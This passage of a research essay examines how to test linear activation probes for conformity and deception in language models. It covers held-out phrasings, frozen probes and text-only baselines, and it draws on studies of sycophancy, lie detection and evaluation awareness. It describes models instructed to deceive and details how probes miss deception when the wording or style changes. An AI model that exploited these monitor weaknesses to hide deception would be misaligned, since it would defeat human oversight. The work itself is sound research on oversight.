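Balanced controls remove only the cues their writer thought of. A probe trained on them may no longer rely on "everyone agrees" but may still rely on other phrases that the training texts use to report agreement. Finding out requires testing the probe on reports of agreement in a form that no training text used.

### Held-out sentences, topics and phrasings

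Researchers routinely hold out some texts for testing, but those texts can be new in several ways. If the training data contain "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe", then "Everyone agrees that the tunnel is safe" is a new sentence, and "Everyone agrees that the vaccine works" also has a new topic. A probe that detects only the phrase "everyone agrees" gets both right. Only a test that replaces the phrase, even if it keeps the topic, can reveal this problem, as with "Nobody disputes that the bridge is safe".

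The way the data are split can greatly affect how much a probe's measured accuracy varies. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 29 datasets. With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where the training data include every source, the standard deviation of accuracy across folds was about 0.01. When the test set was a whole dataset that the probe had not seen, it was 0.25 to 0.30. Datasets differ in more than phrasing, but a random split of consensus texts also fails to test the probe on unfamiliar material, because it puts examples of every phrase into training.

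### Leaving out one family at a time

A phrase family is a group of texts that convey agreement in the same way. The table gives one example from each of five families, each paired with a neutral text that shares its most obvious surface features.

| Family | Consensus text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Universal words | "All the engineers think the bridge is safe" | "All the engineers asked whether the bridge is safe" |
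| Percentages | "97 per cent of the engineers call the bridge safe" | "With 97 per cent of the repairs done, the bridge is safe" |
| Lists of votes | "Ana: safe. Ben: safe. Chloe: safe." | "Deck: safe. Cables: safe. Towers: safe." |
| Denials of dissent | "Nobody disputes that the bridge is safe" | "Nobody has asked whether the bridge is safe" |
| Other languages | "Tout le monde pense que le pont est sûr" | "Tout le monde demande si le pont est sûr" |

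The researcher trains a probe on four families, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every family has been the test family. The researcher should also choose the layer, the token and the cut-off using only the four training families. Choosing the layer that does best on the fifth family would use the test data to build the probe.

Each family needs its own neutral texts. If the only neutral texts were plain English sentences, a probe could pass the test on lists of votes by detecting colons, or the test on French by detecting French. A multilingual model may give "tout le monde" an activation much like that of "everyone", so translating the stock phrase may test little more than whether the probe still works when the spelling changes. The French family should therefore also include translated percentages, votes and denials.

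Leaving a language out of the training data may be the hardest of these tests. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well language learners write, using essays from nine collections in seven languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the probes averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from collections in the training data and 0.379 on essays from a collection left out of training. The collections also differed in topic, task and grading, so the drop can't be attributed to language alone.

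The result for each family should include both the AUROC and the accuracy at the frozen cut-off, because the two can differ widely. In the two-feature model, a probe trained on aliased texts has the score $9c + z$, for cue $c$ and content $z$, and a cut-off of zero. In a new family without the cue, consensus texts score −8 and neutral texts −10. The probe classifies them all as neutral, so its accuracy is 50 per cent, which shows that it depends on the cue. It still scores every consensus text above every neutral one, and the resulting AUROC of 1 shows that the direction contains some information about content. Noise in the activations could easily hide this gap of 2, but would not hide the gap of 20 between the training classes.

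*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a frozen sycophancy probe still worked on new questions, close paraphrases and a new dataset, but at its original cut-off fell to chance on qualitatively different forms of influence. Tests on paraphrases alone would have made the probe look robust. The fall doesn't show that the probe's direction was useless for the new forms, since a shift in all the scores would have the same effect.

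### New phrases with old words

For a probe trained on "everyone agrees", new phrases such as "all experts agree", "everybody agrees" and "there is general agreement" are a weak test because each contains a form of "agree". "Everybody concurs" is not much stronger. It shares no whole word with the original, but language models tend to give synonyms similar activations, so a probe that detects the phrase rather than conformity could still respond to it. A stronger test uses text that conveys agreement in a different way, such as a list of votes.

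*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) shows how much shared wording can inflate a probe's accuracy. The probe classified moral questions by whether they were framed in terms of rules or consequences. When the researchers held out one source of questions at a time, its accuracy was at least 0.90 on three of the four sources. They then rewrote the questions to avoid the wording of the training templates, and accuracy fell to 0.594. Two classifiers that used only word statistics scored 1.000 on the original questions but 0.500 and 0.438 on the rewritten ones.

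So leaving out a source was not enough, presumably because the sources shared wording. The probe did somewhat better than the word-statistics classifiers on the rewritten questions, but a plain keyword search scored 0.750 on them. Some telltale words survived because a question has to indicate its framing somehow. Researchers can check a consensus family the same way before running any probe. If a classifier trained on the words of the other families can sort the held-out family, that family's wording is not new enough.

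### Truth probes and negation

Concern about unfamiliar wording goes back to early work on truth probes. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that existing lie-detection probes failed to generalise, for example to negated statements. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that such failures had made the approach controversial. They built cleaner datasets of simple true and false statements, found that probes trained on one dataset could work on others, and concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly.

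*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) returns to negation. It trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated ones about the same topic, so that only the syntax is new. It hypothesises that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. However, it counts a probe as generalising if its AUROC is above 0.5, which is chance level. A consensus probe with an AUROC of 0.55 on lists of votes would pass, though it would be of no practical use.

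*Truth is Universal* showed that training on both affirmative and negated statements largely solved the original problem. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that a truth probe trained on both kinds can still perform poorly in chats, because its training statements had no chat format. Adding each failed family to the training data may improve a probe, but that family can then no longer test it on unseen wording. At least one family should therefore be kept out of training permanently.

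### Five wordings of an instruction

Jayabahu ran a leave-one-wording-out test on Gemma-2-9B, in the game where the model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The model was instructed either to be honest or to deceive, and the probe had to detect which instruction was present. The instruction pair had five wordings. Each probe was trained on four of them and scored on the fifth, using rounds of the game that were also not in its training data.

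Four of the wordings used contrasting words such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "disclose" and "withhold". Jayabahu wrote the fifth without such words, so its two versions differed only in the stated mapping from true values to answers. The table shows AUROCs by layer.

| Held-out wording | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the four with contrasting words | 0.969 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
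| The one without them | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.867 |
| Mean of all five | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.962 |

At layers 24 and 32, every wording scored at least 0.974, so the probe was not just recognising particular strings. At layers 8 and 16, it failed completely on the wording without contrasting words, but the mean of the five scores still looks respectable. Jayabahu warns against averaging the five results as if they were interchangeable, because only one tests transfer to wording without such words.

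Jayabahu also trained probes on one wording at a time and tested them on each of the others, after predicting the result. At layer 8, transfer among the four wordings with contrasting words averaged 0.948, but transfer from those four to the fifth averaged 0.497. This is consistent with the early-layer probes having learned the contrasting words. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the fifth wording was also the hardest to transfer to at every layer tested. Five wordings from one writer are a small basis for a general claim about which layers are safe.

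A consensus test should include at least one family of wordings that shares no obvious marker with the rest. Lists of votes are a good candidate. An average over families would hide the most informative result if the probe worked on percentages and denials but failed on lists.

### Why the probe must stay frozen

The probe's weights and cut-off must stay as they were after training, because the test is of the original probe. If a researcher retrains the probe on lists of votes, high accuracy on such lists shows only that some linear probe can detect them.

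Retraining can also create differences that have little to do with the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of an instruction about lying to rivals and trained a truth probe on the ally trials of one version. Kept frozen, this probe had an AUROC for truth between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other 14 versions. When a probe was retrained on each version's ally trials, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, two probes that were both perfect on ally trials scored 0.986 and 0.080 on the same rival trials. The model and its activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the choice of probe.

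Jayabahu cites a larger study by Natarajan and colleagues, who trained about 2,000 deception probes with different pairs of instructions and tested them all on the same data. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC. A consensus probe trained on "everyone agrees" may therefore differ a lot from one trained on "there is broad support", even if each classifies examples with its own phrase perfectly.

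A frozen probe can fail even when the model represents the information. When Jayabahu trained probes on a stated bit and applied them to a bit that the model had to infer, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. The information was available, but the old direction did not capture it. If a frozen consensus probe fails on lists of votes, retraining it on those lists can help show whether the model has the information there at all.

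### Changes of style

Some tests change a text's style but not its content. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed four Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, and trained probes to detect which instruction each model had received. On ordinary answers, the best probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, such as pirate, robot and poet. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the superficial cues the probe had learned.

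Kumar next trained probes on ordinary answers and four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. Their average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. He concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data, but this overstates the benefit of more varied data for the largest model, where most of the improvement came with a change from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained only on ordinary answers averaged 0.485 on the same four unseen styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34.

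A similar test for a consensus probe could use reports of agreement written as text messages, meeting minutes or verse. It would show whether the probe tolerates irrelevant changes, but it can't replace a test on new phrase families, because a text message can still contain the cue "everyone agrees".

### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) is the most systematic study of how a probe depends on the wording of its training prompts. It examines evaluation awareness, which researchers usually measure with a difference-of-means direction between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël points out that the method doesn't specify how to word either kind of prompt.

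He wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair was wrapped around exactly the same tasks, so only the wrappers could make the resulting directions differ. He scored each direction on 400 prompts from an existing dataset by taking the best layer,

$$\text{score} = \max_\ell \left|\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|$$

and correlated the scores with the logarithm of model size for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Across the 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. One announcement gave +0.94 when Noël contrasted it with a description of an agent in the middle of a job, −0.02 with a description of a busy programming interface, and −0.82 with a description of a private chat. A researcher could have found that awareness increases with size, decreases with size or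 has nothing to do with it.

Correlations over four models are unstable. Noël calculates that even if every slope were pure noise, all six announcements would show both signs with a probability of 0.83. Splitting the test prompts in half gives better evidence. The slopes from the two halves agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set. So each pair of wrappers gave a fairly stable slope, and the slopes differed from pair to pair. The results of two published studies that disagreed about the sign both fall within Noël's range.

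For a consensus probe, the directions are more relevant than the trend with model size. Two directions from the same pair of wrappers but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. More tasks could not have brought the directions from different pairs closer together, since a single task already gave nearly the same direction as the full set (cosine similarity 0.9925).

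Directions for the same concept can thus overlap but still mostly differ. In Noël's breakdown, all the wrappers shared 27.3 per cent of the variation in direction, while 39.9 per cent was specific to the announcement and 31.5 per cent to the description of ordinary use.

Averaging over phrasings helps to isolate the common part. Suppose each phrasing's direction has length 1 and is the sum of a common vector and an unrelated vector of its own, and that any two directions have a cosine of $\rho$. The average of $k$ directions then has a cosine with the common vector of

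$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.375$, this is 0.61 for one phrasing, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. The common vector might not represent the intended concept, because the phrasings may also share an unwanted feature.

Noël's wrappers probably overstate the effect of wording alone, because they also differ in meaning. One warns that human supervisors are watching for misconduct, and a model might reasonably represent this differently from an ordinary benchmark. Consensus phrasings can have the same problem, since "97 per cent of the engineers" describes a weaker consensus than "all the engineers". Researchers should compare rewordings of the same fact as well as phrasings from different families.

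Taking the best score across many layers and ignoring its sign gives even a meaningless direction a score well above zero. Noël tested the published directions of one earlier study by randomly flipping the sign of each training difference. The scrambled directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. The two classes of test prompt also differed so much in form that a classifier using only word counts had an AUROC of 0.993. Anyone who reports a consensus probe's score at its best layer should therefore also report how well scrambled directions do at their best layers.

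### Phrasing as the unit of analysis

If the claim is that a probe detects consensus in any wording, the phrasings used to test it are a sample from a much larger population. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named the error of ignoring this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experiment with many subjects but only a few words can show how people respond to those words, but it may provide little evidence about words in general. Noël applies the same argument to prompts.

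He uses a reliability coefficient, which is near 1 when differences in score mostly reflect differences between models and near 0 when they mostly reflect other things. For $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of test items it is

$$R = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{W}{k} + \dfrac{I}{n} + \dfrac{E}{kn}}$$

Here $M$ is the variance between models, $W$ and $I$ measure how much the ranking of the models changes with the wording and with the items, and $E$ is the remaining variance. With one wording and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018. No number of extra items could raise it above 0.021, but extra wordings could raise it to 0.541. Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score.

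Noël recommends about nine wordings for a comparison between models, assuming the models really differ as much as published scores suggest. These figures come from only four models. In two other model families, the model accounted for more of the variance (3.2 and 13.1 per cent), but the wording still affected the ranking more than the items did.

An invented example shows what this means for a single consensus probe. Suppose a researcher tests it on 500 sentences, 100 from each of five new phrasings, and finds accuracies of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55. The mean is 0.81. If the 500 sentences were independent, the 95 per cent margin would be

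$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{500}} \approx 0.03$$

But sentences with the same phrasing tend to succeed or fail together. With the phrasing as the unit, there are five observations with a standard deviation of 0.216. The multiplier for five observations is 2.78, so the margin is

$$2.78 \times \frac{0.216}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.27$$

The first calculation gives an accuracy range of 0.78 to 0.84. The second gives a range from 0.54, barely above chance, to the maximum of 1. The second is the right one for a claim about phrasings in general, but it is rough because it uses only five values.

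Adding more sentences for each of the five phrasings would hardly help, because the margin would still be about 0.26 even with an unlimited number. Spreading the same 500 sentences over twenty phrasings would reduce the margin to about 0.10, if the new phrasings varied as much as the old ones.

The five accuracies also show that the probe works well on three phrasings and hardly at all on two. No margin shows this, and the mean of 0.81 describes none of the five. Jayabahu's warning against averaging therefore complements Noël's argument. Phrasings within a family, such as twenty ways to deny that anyone disagrees, can reasonably count as a random sample. But the families are few, and researchers choose them because they differ, so each should have its own result and margin.

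*Talked Out of the Truth* applies this approach to behaviour. For each kind of pressure on a model, the researchers wrote three further paraphrases and fitted a statistical model that let the sycophancy rate vary by paraphrase. The rate varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between paraphrases of the same kind. That was enough to identify the two strongest kinds, but not to rank all the weaker ones.

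Testing a probe on one new family of wordings is not enough, however many sentences the family contains. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests how well several contrastive directions for evaluation awareness predict when a model outputs a certain marker. One direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but each direction's median AUROC across four benchmarks was between 0.45 and 0.56.

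### What success would leave open

If a frozen probe scores high on every left-out family and low on decoys, the phrase "everyone agrees" can't explain the result, and consensus content is the most likely explanation. The probe could still be detecting something that accompanies consensus in every family, such as the mention of several people who favour a claim. Adding texts in which three engineers call the bridge safe and three call it unsafe would test that possibility.

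High scores on new phrasings would not show that the probe detects conformity, because every label in the test still describes the text. At layer 32, Jayabahu's instruction probes recognised the instruction to deceive in every held-out wording. Jayabahu then checked whether, in rival trials with that instruction, the probes gave higher scores when the model obeyed and lied than when it disobeyed. Only two of the wordings had enough trials of both kinds. Scores tended to be higher when the model lied for one wording (AUROC 0.652) and lower for the other (AUROC 0.200).

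Kumar's probes had a similar limitation. In 29 to 41 per cent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. For the largest model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on those where the model had lied. A consensus probe could likewise score a prompt as high when the model keeps its own answer as when it switches to the group's.

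## Does the probe do better than a classifier that sees only the text?

If the labels describe the text, a classifier with no access to the language model may predict them as well as the probe does. A text-only baseline is such a classifier, trained on the same texts and labels as the probe. Comparing the two shows how much of the probe's accuracy the wording could explain. The comparisons below concern probes for sycophancy, tool use and high-stakes requests, so they apply to consensus probes only by analogy.

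### From word counts to embeddings

Apart from a keyword search, the simplest baseline is a logistic regression on a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. The regression learns a weight for each word. On pairs such as "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" and "The bridge is safe", it would give "everyone" and "agrees" large weights and classify every text correctly.

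TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) adjusts the counts so that words found in most texts matter less. In its basic form, the value of word $t$ in text $d$ is

$$\text{tfidf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d)\,\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of texts that contain the word. Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts. With natural logarithms, one occurrence of "the" counts for 0 if the word is in every text, "everyone" counts for 0.69 if it is in half of them, and "unanimous" counts for 4.61 if it is in ten. The adjustment adds no information, but it affects penalised regression, because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight. Here it makes the stock phrase harder to use and rare words easier, so it makes sense to try plain counts as well.

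N-grams are sequences of adjacent words or characters, so they preserve some of the word order. The sentences "Not everyone who inspected the bridge agrees that it is safe" and "Everyone who inspected the bridge agrees that it is not safe" contain the same eleven words, so a bag-of-words classifier gives them the same score, even though only the second reports a consensus. A classifier that also uses word pairs can distinguish them, because the first contains "not everyone" and the second contains "not safe".

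A sentence embedding is a single vector that a separate neural network computes from the whole text. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so a logistic regression on these vectors can handle many paraphrases. But the embedding may represent consensus content. If a consensus probe only matches this baseline, both may be detecting that content.

The language model's own input embeddings provide one more comparison. These are the vectors $e_v$ that the model looks up for each token $v$ before its first layer. A linear probe on their average over a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_T$, gives the score

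$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{x_t} = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{T}\,(w \cdot e_v)$$

where $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs. This is a bag of words in which token $v$ has the weight $w \cdot e_v$. If "concurs" has a similar vector to "agrees", it gets a similar weight even if it never occurs in the training texts. A probe on a later layer should therefore beat this baseline on new synonyms before anyone credits it with more than recognising related words.

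### When the words are enough

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had just given in to a user. Each conversation began with a false claim or a strong opinion from the user and a scripted reply that disagreed. The user then pushed back with one of ten phrases, such as "No, that's not right", and Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B answered. GPT-5 labelled the answer sycophantic if it accepted the false claim or endorsed the opinion. Each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations.

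The probes used the model's activations at the token that closes its answer, while a TF-IDF classifier used the answer's text. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Model | Kind of sycophancy | Probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

In Gemma, the probe and the text-only classifier performed almost equally well. This may be because Gemma's wording differed between the two kinds of answer. In the sample answers, it gave in with phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and held out with "Okay, I understand you disagree." Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemma probes may partly rely on such surface features.

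A tie shows that the words are enough for the task, but the probe may still use something else. In the two-feature model with activations $(c, 3z)$, for cue $c$ and content $z$, the probe's score is $c + 9z$, which depends mainly on the content. A bag of words would tie with it on the aliased training texts, because the cue always gives the right label there. The probe's lead must also be small when the baseline is almost perfect. TF-IDF scored 0.97, so no probe could have beaten it by more than 0.03.

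Comparing the errors of the probe and the text-only classifier gives somewhat better evidence. If each is wrong on 10 per cent of the texts, both will be wrong on about 1 per cent if their errors are unrelated, and on 10 per cent if their errors are identical. A large overlap suggests that the probe relies on the same words as the text-only classifier, though some texts may simply be hard for any classifier.

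### What a win could mean

The gap was larger in Llama, especially for opinions. Baez and colleagues infer that the activations contain some structure that is not recoverable from the text alone. Taken literally, this can't be right. A given model computes its activation $h$ from the text $x$, so $h$ can't carry more information about a label $y$ than $x$ does:

$$I(h; y) \le I(x; y)$$

In principle, a good enough text classifier can match any probe. If a probe outperforms a text classifier, that shows only that the probe extracted something that particular classifier did not.

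The probe might have won in Llama because the activation at the end of the answer can reflect the user's claim and the pushback, while the TF-IDF classifier had only the answer. Whether an answer endorses the user's opinion can depend on what that opinion was. The smaller gaps could also be due to chance, though the gap of 0.08 is harder to explain that way. Each test set had about 100 conversations, which gives an AUROC near 0.9 a standard error of about 0.03, and averaging over five random splits reduces this only partly.

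The transfer results have no text-only baseline. Probes trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma, but 0.61 in Llama. Probes trained on opinion sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.87 on factual sycophancy in Gemma and 0.70 in Llama. The difference-of-means directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds similarly and Llama represents them more distinctly.

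Gemma may instead just use the same phrases in both situations. In the paper's examples, it begins with the same sentence, "Okay, I understand you disagree," when it resists a false claim and when it resists an opinion. Training a TF-IDF classifier on one kind of sycophancy and testing it on the other would check this explanation. If the classifier also transferred well on Gemma's answers and poorly on Llama's, the contrast between the models could come from how they phrase their replies.

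### Sentences that change the answer

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) report that the probe beat the text-only classifier by a larger margin in one model and lost to it in another. They studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. A user suggested a wrong answer to a science question that the model usually got right by itself. For each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers had the model finish 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. They called the sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least a chosen threshold.

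The probes read the last token of each sentence. The table compares them with TF-IDF and a keyword search at a threshold of 20 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two classes' accuracies, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Model | Probe | TF-IDF | Keyword | Probe minus TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | 56.0% | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | 50.4% | −0.4 |
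| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | 53.3% | +2.9 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | 50.3% | −8.7 |

The keyword search looked only for the word "user", which was ten times as common in the Llama model's sycophantic anchors as in sentences that committed it to the correct answer. A word can be much more common in one class and still be missing from most of its sentences, so searching for one word is a very weak baseline. Duszenko and colleagues take the search's low accuracy as ruling out simple vocabulary confounds, but TF-IDF reached 72 to 77 per cent using only vocabulary.

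Duszenko and colleagues conclude from the 15-point gap that sycophancy in the Llama model is an internal state that isn't evident from the text. The gap is evidence that the probe uses information beyond single words, but the probe may have had other advantages. They don't specify whether TF-IDF was given only the sentence or also the reasoning before it, whereas an activation can reflect everything up to that point. An activation can also reflect the sentence's position, which is informative because sycophantic anchors were most common in the first 5 to 15 per cent of the reasoning.

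The way the researchers split the data may also have raised the probe's score. They describe the splits only as random, and the Llama model's 1,462 sycophantic anchors (at a stricter threshold of 50 points) came from just 101 conversations. If sentences from one conversation ended up in both the training and the test data, the probe could have scored higher by recognising the conversation. Keeping each conversation entirely in one split would prevent this. The text classifier would also be a fairer baseline if its input included the preceding text and the sentence's position.

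TF-IDF beat the probe in Falcon, a model that combines transformer layers with another architecture called Mamba. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that Falcon stores the relevant information in Mamba components that their probes did not read. They didn't test those components, and a fault in the probing, such as a failure in training, is at least as plausible. They list layer 34 as the one selected for Falcon, but elsewhere report that probes there scored exactly 50 per cent, which is what a classifier scores if it puts every sentence in the same class.

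### Whether later layers leave the wording behind

A probe on a late layer might avoid the problem if a model gradually turns words into meanings. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested for this change at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, and of two models specialised in producing sentence embeddings. They used sets of three texts: an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a distractor $d$ that shares many words with the original but has a different meaning. For consensus, these might be "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe", "Nobody disputes the safety of the bridge" and "Everyone agrees to check that the bridge is safe".

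A layer passes the test on a set if

$$D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,d),\, D(p,d)\}$$

where $D$ is the distance between two texts' activations after scaling each to length 1. In other words, the two texts with the same meaning must be closest together.

Failures occurred at all depths, though less often in later layers than around the middle. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation and kept most of the words. Decoys such as "Not everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" are probably closer to this harder kind. On one of the two datasets, the last token's activation did consistently worse than an average over all tokens, which matters because many probes read the last token.

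Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify each input token from the activation at its own position. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, lowest around the middle of the model, and recovered somewhat before declining near the end. Shared words caused the most failures in roughly the same layers where tokens were hardest to identify. So even if a probe can't recover the word "everyone" from a layer's activations, the word may still influence them.

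The distance test doesn't show that a particular probe follows the wording, because distance depends on every coordinate and a probe uses only one direction. In the two-feature model with activations $(3c, z)$, the original is at $(3, 1)$, the distractor at $(3, -1)$ and the paraphrase at $(-3, 1)$. The layer fails the test because the original is much closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase, but a probe that uses only the second coordinate still classifies all three correctly. Wording remains available to a probe at every depth, so a probe on a late layer needs a text-only baseline as much as one on an early layer does.

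### Cleaning the data with a baseline

A bag-of-words classifier can also help before any probe is trained. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. When they simply asked GPT-4o for training examples, the examples relied too much on a few telltale words. They changed how they generated the examples, then used a bag-of-words classifier to remove those in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" influenced the classification too much.

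Filtering didn't remove every cue. Their probe on Llama-3.3-70B classified a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and deleting "emergency" changed the classification. Phrases such as "minor wound" still led it to misclassify some serious situations, although the filter targeted the word "minor".

Filtering can also distort a later comparison with the baseline. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier labels 80 of 100 test texts correctly, and the researcher discards 60 of those 80 because they seem too easy. Its accuracy on the remaining 40 texts is 50 per cent, and a probe could look far better just because of the selection. It is safer to filter only the training texts and retrain the baseline on what remains.

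McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with language models that classified the conversations from the text. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe found 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases and the best language model found 55 per cent. This comparison is the right one for deciding which detector to use, a choice in which it also matters that the probe needs much less computation. It can't show whether the probe relies on wording, because a language model can also recognise content. Testing that requires a baseline whose limits are known.

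### Why decoys and new phrasings are the best test

A bag-of-words classifier can label every ordinary consensus pair correctly, so a probe cannot do better on those pairs. It can do better on decoys and held-out phrasings. After training on sentences such as "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" and "Erin writes that the bridge is safe", a bag-of-words classifier will label the decoy "Not everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" as consensus. It has no basis for classifying the held-out phrasing "Nobody disputes that the bridge is safe", because neither "nobody" nor "disputes" occurred in training. A probe that classifies both kinds of text correctly must use information that the bag-of-words classifier lacks.

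The tool-use probes show how much the choice of test can matter. Choo and colleagues compared them with three text-only baselines on ordinary requests and on their 220 requests with misleading wording. The table gives the share of requests for which each classifier got all three properties right.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
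| TF-IDF on words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same with character sequences added | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes beat the best baseline by 6.5 to 8.8 points on ordinary requests and by about 20 to 24 points on misleading ones, so the ordinary test understated their advantage. Sentence embeddings did no better overall than word statistics on the misleading requests, so these requests were difficult even for a baseline that can handle paraphrases.

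Some of the misleading requests concerned whether the answer needed further processing, such as a calculation. On these, both word-based baselines were right 44.3 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss, which suggests that the cues did point to the wrong label. The sentence embeddings were right 55.7 per cent of the time and the Llama-3.1-8B probe 67.1 per cent.

The probes also became less accurate on the misleading requests, which suggests that they used some of the same cues, though less heavily. The results also don't rule out that the probes used subtler patterns of wording that none of the three baselines captured. For example, a probe could beat a bag of words on "Not everyone agrees" by detecting the pair "not everyone", without representing how many people hold the view.

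Anyone testing a consensus probe should therefore break down both the probe's and the baselines' results by kind of decoy and family of phrasings. If a classifier that uses word pairs matches the probe on negated decoys but fails on lists of votes, only the lists provide evidence that the probe detects more than word pairs. The baselines should include a keyword search written by hand for the held-out family of phrasings, since a keyword search beat the probe in *Rule vs. Consequence* on the reworded moral questions.

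## Can the label be the model's change of answer?

If the label describes the text, some pattern in the wording may always explain a probe's success. A researcher can avoid this by adding the same consensus message to every question and labelling each example by whether the model changed its answer to match the group's. "Everyone agrees" then occurs in every example, so it can't predict the label. The label also comes closer to measuring conformity, which is a change of answer.

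### One message and two answers

The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model each question alone many times, and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Pick one of its less frequent answers as the group's view.
3. Ask again with a fixed message, such as "Everyone agrees that the answer is B", and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
4. Label the example by whether the group's answer became clearly more frequent.
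5. Train the probe on activations from the prompt with the message, at the last token before the model's answer.

The fixed wording is the same in both classes, so it cancels out in a difference-of-means direction. The letter in the message still varies, and it will predict the label if the model switches to A more readily than to D. Each question should therefore appear with its options in several orders.

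A probe trained on this label can at best predict whether the model will yield to a reported consensus. It doesn't detect consensus, because every training text reports one. Its score for "The bridge is safe", which reports none, would have no clear meaning.

### Measuring the change

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou provide a good model for the measurement. They used ten sentences with a missing word and first had each of six models fill the blank 100 times. They then offered four words, from which the model chose 100 times alone and 100 times after being told the choices of one, two, five or ten other participants. These participants all backed the same word, which was the one in a chosen pair that the model had picked less often alone. If the model picked it in $k_0$ of $N_0$ trials alone and in $k_n$ of $N_n$ trials with $n$ participants, the conformity shift is

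$$\Delta_n = \frac{k_n}{N_n} - \frac{k_0}{N_0}$$

They tested each shift for significance and corrected for the number of tests. When the group backed another word that the model often wrote by itself, the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten.

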